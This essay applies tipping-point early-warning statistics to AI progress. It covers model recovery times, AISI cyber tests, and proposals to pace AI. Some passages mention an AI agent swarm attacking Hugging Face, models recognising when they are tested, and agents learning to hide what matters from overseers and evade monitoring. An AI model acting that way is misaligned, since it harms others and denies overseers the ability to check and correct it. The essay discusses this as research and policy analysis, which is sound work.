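A model can get stuck repeating the same phrase, and Farid treats this as a ball trapped in a well. In two families of small open models, GPT-2 and Pythia, the chance of escaping at each token followed exp(−B/T), the law for a particle that noise knocks out of a well. Here B is the gap between the model's score for the repeated token and its score for the best alternative, and T is the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks tokens. For an escape to become likely within N tokens, N × exp(−B/T) must be about 1,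 so T must be about B/ln N, and longer texts need less randomness. But this is noise-induced tipping, and the well gets deeper while the loop is running, because B grows at first and then levels off.

For training, recovery would mean that the loss returns to its trend after a spike. In the simplest case, each step multiplies a deviation in the weights by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If ηh is 0.01, a deviation shrinks to 37% of its original size in about 100 steps. If a run takes 100,000 steps over 100 days, each step lasts about 86 seconds and recovery takes about 2.4 hours, a tiny fraction of the forcing time.

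However, Farid notes that at the step sizes developers use in practice, training sits at the boundary of linear stability, where ηh is about 2 in the steepest directions. The multiplier there is −1, so a deviation flips sign at every step and hardly shrinks. As training approaches this boundary, the variance rises but the lag-1 autocorrelation falls towards −1, so a test that looks for autocorrelation near 1 would miss the approach. Training can also cross the boundary without failing. In Farid's experiments on a small transformer, several curvatures stayed 5% to 14% above the linear stability limit without the run diverging.

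The larger difficulty is that growth in the industry's compute doesn't affect a training run already under way. Within a run, the forcing would be something like the learning rate or the mix of training data. If a run meets the time-scale condition, researchers can study the stability of that run, but not of AI progress as a whole.

Farid also describes two effects that break the separation. First, a model can learn from examples in its prompt, and in simple cases its layers then carry out something like training steps, so the fast process resembles the slow one. Second, when developers train a model on model-generated text, the fast process drives the slow one. The second effect matters more here because it links one generation of models to the next.

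### From one model to the next

If capability follows a path set by compute, a developer whose model falls below that path can often correct the shortfall through post-training, the training that follows pretraining. OpenAI released successive numbered versions a median of 56 days apart between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This interval is a rough estimate of how long one correction takes, since some versions may have taken longer to prepare and overlapped with others. Over 56 days, frontier training compute grows by about 28% and effective compute by about 80%.

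A flaw in pretraining takes longer to correct. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. In nine months, frontier training compute more than triples. The trend would therefore have moved a long way by the time the corrected model returned to it, which makes it hard to separate recovery from ordinary progress.

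### Recovery in the rest of society

When a new model makes it easier to find security holes, the number of exploitable holes should rise and then fall as defenders patch them. Emergency patches can take days, while neglected systems stay vulnerable for years. These times can be compared with how long defenders have before attackers get the same capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent models with downloadable weights matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Attackers can run a downloaded model without the original developer's safeguards, so defenders have about half a year to fix what the closed model could find.

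Developers can give defenders a head start. Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to the US government and selected cyber defenders (Newsroom America, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model*, 2026). But it opened the model to everyone on 10 November, less than four weeks after announcing it (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

Users and firms adapt by changing how they work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, among contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the share of working days on which someone completed a very demanding piece of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. Some of that rise must come from better models rather than better habits. Still, one would expect people at the developer itself to adapt unusually fast, so if they were still changing how they worked after a year, most firms probably need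 longer. Physical adaptation is slower still, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

Legislation is the slowest candidate. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. A law that uses a fixed compute threshold to decide which models it covers can become outdated in less time than that. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

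The last column of the table is the forcing time divided by the recovery time. The forcing time is 17 months for a threshold at ten times today's training compute. A rolling window is usable only if the ratio is at least 100.

| Process | What returns to what | Recovery time | Growth in training compute meanwhile | Forcing time divided by recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | Loss returns to its trend after a spike | About 2 hours, in the example | Almost none | About 5,000 |
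| Post-training | Capability returns to the path set by compute | About 8 weeks | 1.3× | 9 |
| Full retraining | Capability returns to the path set by compute | Up to 9 months | 3.3× | 2 |
| Patching | Exploitable holes fall to their earlier number | 4 to 7 months available | 1.7× to 2.6× | 2.5 to 4 |
| Working habits | Practice catches up with the models | More than a year | More than 5× | Less than 1.4 |
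| Data centres | Capacity catches up with demand | About 2 years | About 29× | 0.7 |
| Legislation | Rules again fit the models they cover | More than 3 years | About 200× | 0.4 |

### Where the condition could hold

The table does not rule out all uses of early-warning statistics for AI, because many processes around a deployed model settle within hours or days. For example, a company might track how quickly the rate of successful attacks on a model's safeguards returns to normal after someone publishes a new technique. If that takes a day, a window of 20 relaxation times lasts 20 days, and even fast-growing compute changes little in that time.

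However, each new version may change the baseline, so the window should also fit between releases. With 56 days between versions, the window can span 20 relaxation times only if the relaxation time is at most 2.8 days. That seems feasible for some services. The statistics would then describe the resilience of one deployed system under growing use or more determined attacks, which is useful to know but much narrower than a warning about AI progress.

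Early-warning statistics are of little use when recovery takes as long as a model generation. Defenders would still be patching the security holes one model had found when the next model found more. The statistics would then reflect the unfinished recovery, much as the indicators for Europe's second COVID-19 wave mainly tracked the decline of the first.

### A forcing that changes speed

All of these ratios assume that growth continues at its present rate. But the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Frontier training compute cannot keep growing twice as fast as the supply of chips forever. Epoch AI expects the main trends to last until 2030, but it also calculates that about a third of total scaling has come from longer training runs, a source of growth that may run out around 2027.

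Other rates have gone up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI revised its estimate of progress on cyber tasks, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a defender's threshold is ten times the current task length, this revision shortens the forcing time from 27 months to 16. Two newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

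A change of speed can also look like a loss of stability. As in the saddle-node model, capability would lag behind a rising path by the path's speed divided by the return rate α. On the ECI, the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. With a relaxation time of nine months, the lag would grow from 4.5 to 10.5 points even if α stayed the same. A researcher who fitted a single straight line through both periods would see long runs of deviations on the same side of it, and so a higher autocorrelation. To fit separate lines instead, the researcher has to know when the speed changed and start a new baseline there. Pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026, so the latest baseline may be only months old.

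### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI's tests of hacking ability show that there may be little to measure before an abrupt change. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

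In results published on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while both newer models solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure problem. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

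OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 56 days apart. Epoch AI scores them at 162 and 166 on the ECI, a difference equal to about three and a half months of average progress. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, which would still be a large increase from zero.

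No statistic computed from these results could have given warning. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is zero when every run fails or every run succeeds. Lag-1 autocorrelation is undefined in both cases. The variance would have risen only for a model that sometimes succeeded, and AISI has reported no such model.

The underlying change may nevertheless have been gradual. Breaking into a network takes many steps, and a single failure can end the attempt. If an attack requires 20 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of runs, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it in 82%. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the same two models on other tasks and found graded gains. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges,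 from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

So the jump on Zero Energy need not mean that AI crossed a bifurcation. A steep but smooth rise in ability would look the same on a test scored only by complete success. Irregular's results are more detailed, but they also consist of one value before the change and one after, which is not enough to estimate a return rate. AISI expects to test models from other companies, and Claude Fable 5.1's ECI score of 164 lies between those of the two OpenAI models. A partial success rate for Claude Fable 5.1 would suggest a steep rise, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

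## Tipping caused by the speed of change

In the examples so far, fast forcing mostly made an approaching bifurcation harder to detect. In rate-induced tipping, the system tips because the forcing changes too fast, even though it would be stable if the forcing were held at any value along the way.

In autumn 2026, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on the pace of AI, partly because they fear that safety work can't keep up. Falling behind is not enough to count as rate-induced tipping in the mathematical sense, although the two sound similar.

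### A bowl that moves

Ashwin, Wieczorek, Vitolo and Cox proposed a simple model of rate-induced tipping in 2012. The state x and the forcing λ follow

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, dλ/dt = r,

where r is the speed of the forcing and μ is now a positive constant, not the stable state. If λ stands still, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ, the bottom of the bowl, and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ, the rim. A change in λ moves both by the same amount and leaves the shape of the bowl alone, so the return rate is 2√μ everywhere. A researcher who held λ at one value after another and measured the recovery each time would find no sign of danger.

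The danger appears when the position is measured relative to the bowl, as y = x + λ. Since λ grows at speed r,

dy/dt = y² − (μ − r).

This is the same equation with μ − r in place of μ. If r is less than μ, the ball settles at y = −√(μ − r), partway up the side, and travels along with the bowl. As r rises to μ, this resting place merges with the unstable state and disappears, so the critical rate is μ. If r stays above μ, the ball falls further behind until it goes over the rim.

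*Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2018) gives the "compost bomb" as an example from climate science. Microbes in peat release heat as they break down organic matter, and warmer peat decomposes faster. In a model of this process, the soil has a stable state at every fixed air temperature. But if the air warms faster than a critical rate, heat builds up in the soil and the peat releases a sharp pulse of carbon. The soil eventually returns to its stable state, so this kind of tipping is temporary, but by then the carbon is already in the atmosphere.

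Ritchie and Sieber also cite a model of plants and grazing animals. The animals keep the plants down as long as the plants grow slowly, but cannot do so above a critical growth rate.

### How far and for how long

A system may not tip if the forcing exceeds the critical rate only briefly. Ritchie and Sieber studied forcing that rises from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, with μ = 1. Without noise, the system tips only if the forcing's peak speed exceeds 3, which is three times the critical rate for forcing that never stops. At peak speeds between 1 and 3, the stable state moves faster than the system can follow for a while, but slows down before the system tips.

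The same calculation for an S-shaped rise of any height h above 2 gives a critical peak speed of h/(h − 2):

| Total rise in the forcing | Peak speed above which the system tips |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | None |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

The rim is 2 units from the bottom of the bowl, so a rise of less than 2 leaves the ball inside even if it happens instantly. The system tips only if the forcing moves far enough as well as fast enough.

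### Whether the indicators respond

According to Ritchie and Sieber, the 2012 paper saw no reason to expect useful warnings from variance and autocorrelation, since the bowl doesn't change shape. But in a steadily moving bowl the ball rests partway up the side, where the bowl curves less, and small deviations decay at a rate of only 2√(μ − r). With μ = 1 and independent noise of constant strength, the formulas for small deviations give:

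| Speed of the forcing r | Lag behind the bottom of the bowl | Return rate | Variance, relative to r = 0 | Autocorrelation at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |

A slowly rising speed therefore affects the early-warning indicators. Relative to the moving bowl, the system is approaching an ordinary saddle-node bifurcation, with r as the forcing and μ as its critical value. An observer could detect this without knowing λ, because at a constant speed the stable state drifts along a straight line, and the standard procedure removes that trend before computing the indicators. The time-scale condition then applies to changes in r, so r may be large but must not change quickly.

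A sudden jump in speed leaves no trace beforehand. Suppose r jumps from 0 to 1.5. The return rate is 2 until the jump, and afterwards there is no stable state. About 2.7 time units later, the ball passes the last point from which it could still roll back if the forcing stopped. That is between five and six relaxation times, too short for a rolling window that needs to span 20. AI progress may be closer to this case than to a slow rise in speed. For instance, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before.

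Ritchie and Sieber tested a case between these extremes, in which the forcing speeds up and slows down again within a few relaxation times. They added noise to their model and set the peak speed at about 2.8, just below the critical value, so that only a random disturbance could make the system tip. They calculated both indicators from the full probability distribution of the state at each moment, which is like having an unlimited number of runs.

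The autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the forcing was changing fastest, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards. But the system was most likely to tip about 1.5 time units after the forcing changed fastest, so both indicators rose before the most likely time of tipping.

The delay arises because fluctuations take time to build up. As the ball climbs the side of the bowl, the return rate along its path falls, reaching zero only at about the time the forcing is fastest. Deviations then grow for a while instead of shrinking, so the variance keeps rising even as the forcing starts to slow. This is when noise is most likely to push the ball over the rim. Ritchie and Sieber found that the delay is longer when the noise is weaker.

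The autocorrelation appears to lead the variance mostly because the two are scaled differently. At the sampling interval of 0.01, the autocorrelation is approximately 1 − 0.00008/V, where V is the variance. When the variance doubles from 0.004 to 0.008, the autocorrelation rises from 0.98 to 0.99, which is halfway to its maximum of 1. The two indicators carry much the same information here, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

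Rate-induced tipping can therefore give some warning, but someone with a single record could almost never detect it. Only 1.5 time units, or three relaxation times of the resting system, separate the fastest forcing from the most likely time of tipping. That is too short to estimate a trend in variance or autocorrelation reliably.

### Warnings that need a model of the system

Researchers have therefore tried other kinds of warning. Huang, Bathiany, Ashwin and Boers (2024) trained a neural network on simulated systems to estimate the probability that a particular run would tip. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* accepts that this approach can have predictive skill, but notes that it can be hard to explain which features of a run that skill depends on.

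Such a network needs many examples of runs that tip and runs that don't. AI progress is a single run, with no agreed instance of tipping. A researcher could simulate more runs, but the network would then learn the researcher's assumptions about how AI tips.

*Evaluating the skill* proposes a geometric warning instead. For a given future forcing, a boundary separates the states that will recover from those that will tip. Researchers find this boundary by starting with the one that will exist once the forcing has settled and calculating backwards in time. The warning is the distance from the present state to the boundary, with a sign that shows which side the system is on. The calculation requires the system's equations, its present state and its future forcing, but not its past record.

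In the 2012 model, an observer cannot always predict from the ball's past and present whether it will escape, because the outcome can also depend on the future forcing. Suppose μ = 1, the forcing is moving at 0.96 and a random disturbance has pushed the ball to y = 0.5. If the forcing keeps moving at that speed, the boundary is at 0.2, so the ball is already past it and will escape. If the forcing stops immediately, the boundary is at 1 and the ball will roll back.

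Faster forcing can even prevent tipping. *Evaluating the skill* gives an example in which a stable state disappears for a middle range of the forcing and then reappears. If the forcing changes slowly, the system falls into another state while the original one is gone. If it changes quickly, the original state returns before the system has moved far. At an intermediate speed, noise determines whether a run tips or recovers. A system that leaves the region that used to be safe has therefore not necessarily tipped.

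In a simplified model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, the geometric warning compared favourably with simple thresholds. It may be useful where scientists have a reasonable model and can specify a few scenarios for future forcing. They have no such model for AI, and the future forcing depends partly on the pace that companies and governments choose.

### Proposals to pace AI

Anthropic's chief executive made the most direct argument about speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He gave two reasons:

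- Since about the summer of 2026, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. This is called recursive self-improvement.
- A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, no better aligned with human intentions, could cause catastrophic damage.

Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make models safer. He doesn't want to halt development, and he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

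His plan starts with independent evaluators who have employee-like access to AI companies, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

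Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next and takes 56 days, the median interval between OpenAI's numbered versions. If the full length of a wait is added to each generation, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by 20%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 52% to 62%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers can do other work while they wait.

OpenAI's chief scientist instead proposes, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. He suggests "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers would then agree on the next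 limit and milestone.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities as the loss enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be. The loss would take about 11 months to cross that window at the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2022 to 2025, but only about seven weeks at the pace since February 2026.

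### Objections to a limit on loss

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

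凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could evade the limit with almost no downside by changing training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly.

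Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

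Loss is also hard to compare between companies. It is usually averaged per token, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so a common limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

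These objections weaken the case for using loss as the only measure, but Pachocki referred to "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version, in which developers train no models with a lower loss for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways to pace AI, and that a limit on loss could be part of a better regime.

### Limits on a level and limits on a rate

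Pachocki's common limits restrict the level development may reach before something else has to happen. Amodei calls for limits on the rate of progress, and the 14-day wait slows one feedback loop without capping what any model can do.

In the model of the moving bowl, level limits can prevent tipping, as a rate limit can, if the pauses are long enough. Suppose that μ = 1, as before, and the forcing rises in sudden steps of 1.5. If the steps come 2 time units apart, each one pushes the ball towards the rim, but it rolls most of the way back before the next, and the system never tips. If they come 1 time unit apart, the second step pushes the ball over the rim.

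Pachocki's milestone ties the length of the pause to recovery, so nobody has to know the critical rate in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed wait, provided that the milestone measures recovery and developers don't declare it met too early. A fixed wait is easier to verify but may be too short. If a flaw takes about eight weeks to correct in post-training, as the interval between OpenAI's versions suggests, 14 days is too short, but 60 to 90 days might be enough.

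The size of the steps also matters, because in the model a single step of more than 2 tips the system however long the pause before it. A pause in pretraining might make the next step larger. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) relays Anthropic's concern that developers could use the time to find better ways to train models, and might then advance a long way at once when the limit rose.

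To choose safe steps, developers would need to know which capabilities appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), says no one predicted this for the models so far. Developers may therefore need to take small steps and test after each one, even if the limits are easy to measure.

### Falling behind is not enough

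Suppose that developers improve their safety measures x in proportion to how far these fall short of the level λ that present capabilities require:

dx/dt = k(λ − x).

If λ rises at a constant speed r, the shortfall settles at r/k. Doubling the speed doubles the shortfall, but no constant speed makes it grow without limit. The system lags behind λ but has no critical rate, so it can't undergo rate-induced tipping.

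In AI development, the state of the system could be the gap between the oversight that developers have and the oversight that their models require. The speed of progress could cause tipping only if recovery weakened once this gap passed a certain size. The boundary would be the gap beyond which developers could no longer catch up, and the critical rate would be the speed above which progress would push them past it.

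No one has defined these quantities well enough to measure them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* may offer the closest candidates for the state. It proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company allocates its compute. Measuring oversight would be a start, but researchers would also need to estimate how much oversight is enough, because a company might watch more of its agents' actions each year and still fall behind if the agents became better at hiding what matters.

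A boundary is at least plausible. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models to degrade further as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. Developers who fell far behind might then lose the ability to find what they needed to fix. They would resemble the grazing animals in the model Ritchie and Sieber cite, except that AI progress would also be weakening the developers' ability to respond.

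Amodei's position fits the analogy quite well. He believes that developers can build AI safely but that the present pace is dangerous. In terms of the analogy, the safe state still exists at higher levels of capability, and the danger lies in moving there too fast to stay near it. If so, it should not reassure us that developers could handle each new AI model well if progress stopped there.

Some dangers may depend on how capable models become, no matter how slowly developers get there. If no available method can control a sufficiently capable model, the safe state has disappeared and the right analogy is a bifurcation. Slower progress would still help by giving researchers more time to find new methods, but keeping it below a critical rate would not be enough by itself.

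The 2012 model also fits recursive self-improvement badly, because in it the forcing affects the state but the state does not affect the forcing. If AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, its capability affects how fast it improves. Runaway growth would then be an instability of the feedback loop, and it could begin at a critical level of automation even if nothing outside the loop had sped up. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to weaken this loop, which may be worthwhile whether or not a critical rate exists.

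The case for pacing does not depend on rate-induced tipping. Even in the linear example, slower progress leaves a smaller shortfall, which may mean less harm. The tipping model adds the stronger claim that a modest increase in speed could turn a manageable lag into one that grows without limit.

Researchers could test this stronger claim by measuring how far oversight trails capability during several periods of faster and slower progress, and checking whether the lag grows disproportionately with speed. In the linear example, the lag grows in proportion to speed, but in the tipping model, raising the speed by 28%, from 0.75 to 0.96, lengthens the lag by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.8. Researchers would need consistent measurements that continue long enough in each period for the lag to settle. Even then, a disproportionate rise could have other causes, such as companies moving staff from safety work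 to product development when competition intensifies.

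## How much data the statistics need, and how short series mislead

How long a record must be depends on how fast the system recovers and how accurately researchers need to know its return rate. Even if the forcing is slow and the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes, an estimate of that rate from a few dozen observations can be far off by chance.

### The error in one window

When a researcher estimates the lag-1 autocorrelation φ from n evenly spaced observations, the result has a standard error of about

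√((1 − φ²)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between one estimate and the average estimate over many similar records. That average is itself too low, by about

(1 + 3φ)/n,

because the researcher has to estimate the system's mean from the same observations. If a short record happens to lie above the true mean, so does its average, and the deviations from that average look smaller and shorter-lived than the real ones.

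Suppose φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The return rate has then fallen by about two thirds, and a system heading for a saddle-node bifurcation has covered 90% of the distance. With 20 observations in each of two separate windows, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.24, so the real rise of 0.3 amounts to only 1.3 standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors, which happens by chance in about 5% of cases. The last column shows how often they would detect this rise by that rule:

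| Observations in each window | Standard error of the difference | Rise of 0.3, in standard errors | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 2.8 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 4.0 | 98% |

The bias makes detection slightly harder still, because it is larger at higher autocorrelation. With 20 observations, it shrinks the average measured rise from 0.30 to about 0.26.

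Variance is no easier to estimate. When φ is 0.8, each observation largely repeats the one before, so 20 observations give about as much information about the variance as four independent ones. The standard error of the estimate is then about two thirds of the variance, and it grows as φ approaches 1.

### Why denser sampling helps only up to a point

Measuring more often increases n, but it also makes neighbouring observations more alike. The error in φ shrinks, yet a given error in φ now means a larger error in the return rate, because α = −ln φ/Δ and the interval Δ is smaller. At short intervals these effects cancel and Δ drops out of the formula. The relative error of α is then about

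√(2/(αT)),

where T is the length of the record and αT is the number of relaxation times it spans. The bias turns into an overestimate of α by a fraction of about 4/(αT), so short records make a system look more stable than it is.

| Relaxation times in the record | Random error of α | Bias of α | Length if recovery takes a week | Length if recovery takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | +40% | 10 weeks | 2.5 years |
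| 20 | 32% | +20% | 20 weeks | 5 years |
| 50 | 20% | +8% | About 1 year | 12.5 years |
| 200 | 10% | +2% | About 4 years | 50 years |

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit when they simulated a honey bee colony whose foragers died at a rising rate. They sampled the colony at intervals from a tenth of a day to 200 days. In a one-year record, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a lasting significant trend at any interval. In a 10,000-day record, both showed one after about 1,600 days, provided the observations were less than 100 days apart.

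Long windows also make estimates out of date. An estimate reflects the average state of the system over the window, so it lags the present by half the window's length. If the relaxation time is three months and the window spans 50 relaxation times, the lag is more than six years.

### How slow the forcing must be

A long window is useful only if the forcing changes little while it lasts. To keep the random error of α down to a fraction ε, the window must span 2/ε² relaxation times. If the forcing may cover at most a fraction f of the remaining distance to the bifurcation in that time, then

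τ_λ/τ_x ≥ 2/(fε²).

The earlier minimum forcing time of 100 relaxation times is based on windows of 20 relaxation times and f = 1/5, which implies an error of 32%. Reducing the error to 20% requires a forcing time of at least 250 relaxation times, and reducing it to 10% requires at least 1,000.

This is enough for one estimate, but a warning requires a trend. Suppose a researcher compares a window at the start with one that begins when the system has covered 75% of the distance to the tipping point and α has halved. Each window must span about 50 of the original relaxation times for the halving to equal two standard errors. Only a quarter of the forcing time is left when the second window begins, and the window should use at most a fifth of that remaining quarter. The forcing time at the start must therefore be at least 1,000 relaxation times, and even then the researcher has only about an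 even chance of a significant result. Fitting a model to the whole record would require a somewhat shorter forcing time, since it also uses the data between the windows.

If the threshold is at ten times today's training compute, a single estimate with 20% error would require the system to recover within about two days, and comparing two windows would require it to recover within about half a day.

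Simulations by Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, seem to allow much faster forcing. The team moved a system 90% of the way to a saddle-node bifurcation at many different speeds, and tried window lengths from 1% to 99% of the record. With the best window, variance and autocorrelation had some skill when the forcing time was more than about 13 times the system's initial relaxation time. With a poorly chosen window, the forcing time had to be more than about 130 times the initial relaxation time.

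But "some skill" means only that the indicators distinguished approaching transitions from stable runs better than guessing would, not that anyone could estimate the return rate accurately. Clarke and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations to find the best window, whereas an observer with a single record has to guess it.

### Trends that arise by chance

Rolling windows make a chance trend look much more convincing than it is. In a record of 200 observations with a window of 100, neighbouring windows share 99 observations, so each value of the indicator is nearly the same as the last. The record contains only two windows that don't overlap, and one slow drift between them can produce a long run of rising values and a Kendall's tau near 1. A tau of 0.13 would be significant if the 101 values were independent, but that threshold is too low for overlapping windows.

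In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show a stable simulated population whose autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7. They also simulated hundreds of records with and without an approaching bifurcation. In both groups, tau was spread across most of its range, so a high value was weak evidence that a bifurcation was approaching.

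The artificial series of the standard procedure allow for this, provided that the researcher analyses them with the same overlapping windows. Creating them by shuffling the observations at random would destroy the autocorrelation and make almost any real record look unusual. But even if the artificial series preserve the record's autocorrelation, a short record may understate that of the system. The artificial series will then understate it too, and may reach high values of tau too rarely.

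Boettiger and Hastings propose fitting two models instead, one with a constant return rate and one that approaches a saddle-node bifurcation at a steady speed. Their indicator is how much better the second model fits. To measure its error rates, they simulated 500 records from each fitted model and repeated the analysis on all of them. They did this for a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to a glaciation:

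| Record | Observations | Transitions detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model comparison | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, a rise in variance was about as common in stable records as in those approaching a transition. The model comparison did better, but it missed two thirds of the transitions in records of 16 observations. On the simulated population, it lost its advantage when the required detection rate was high. Results on real systems would probably be worse, because these test records came from the same two models that the method fits.

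### Windows, filters and instruments

Researchers must also choose a window and a method of removing the trend, and they can easily choose the ones that give the result they hope for. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried four ways to remove trends from monthly plankton counts and four ways to handle the seasons, 16 combinations in all. To give the indicators a favourable test, they openly selected the combination that worked best for each type of indicator, which differed between types. Someone who ran 16 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and reported only the strongest result would have a 56% risk of reporting a false alarm. Tests on the same data are not independent, so the true risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

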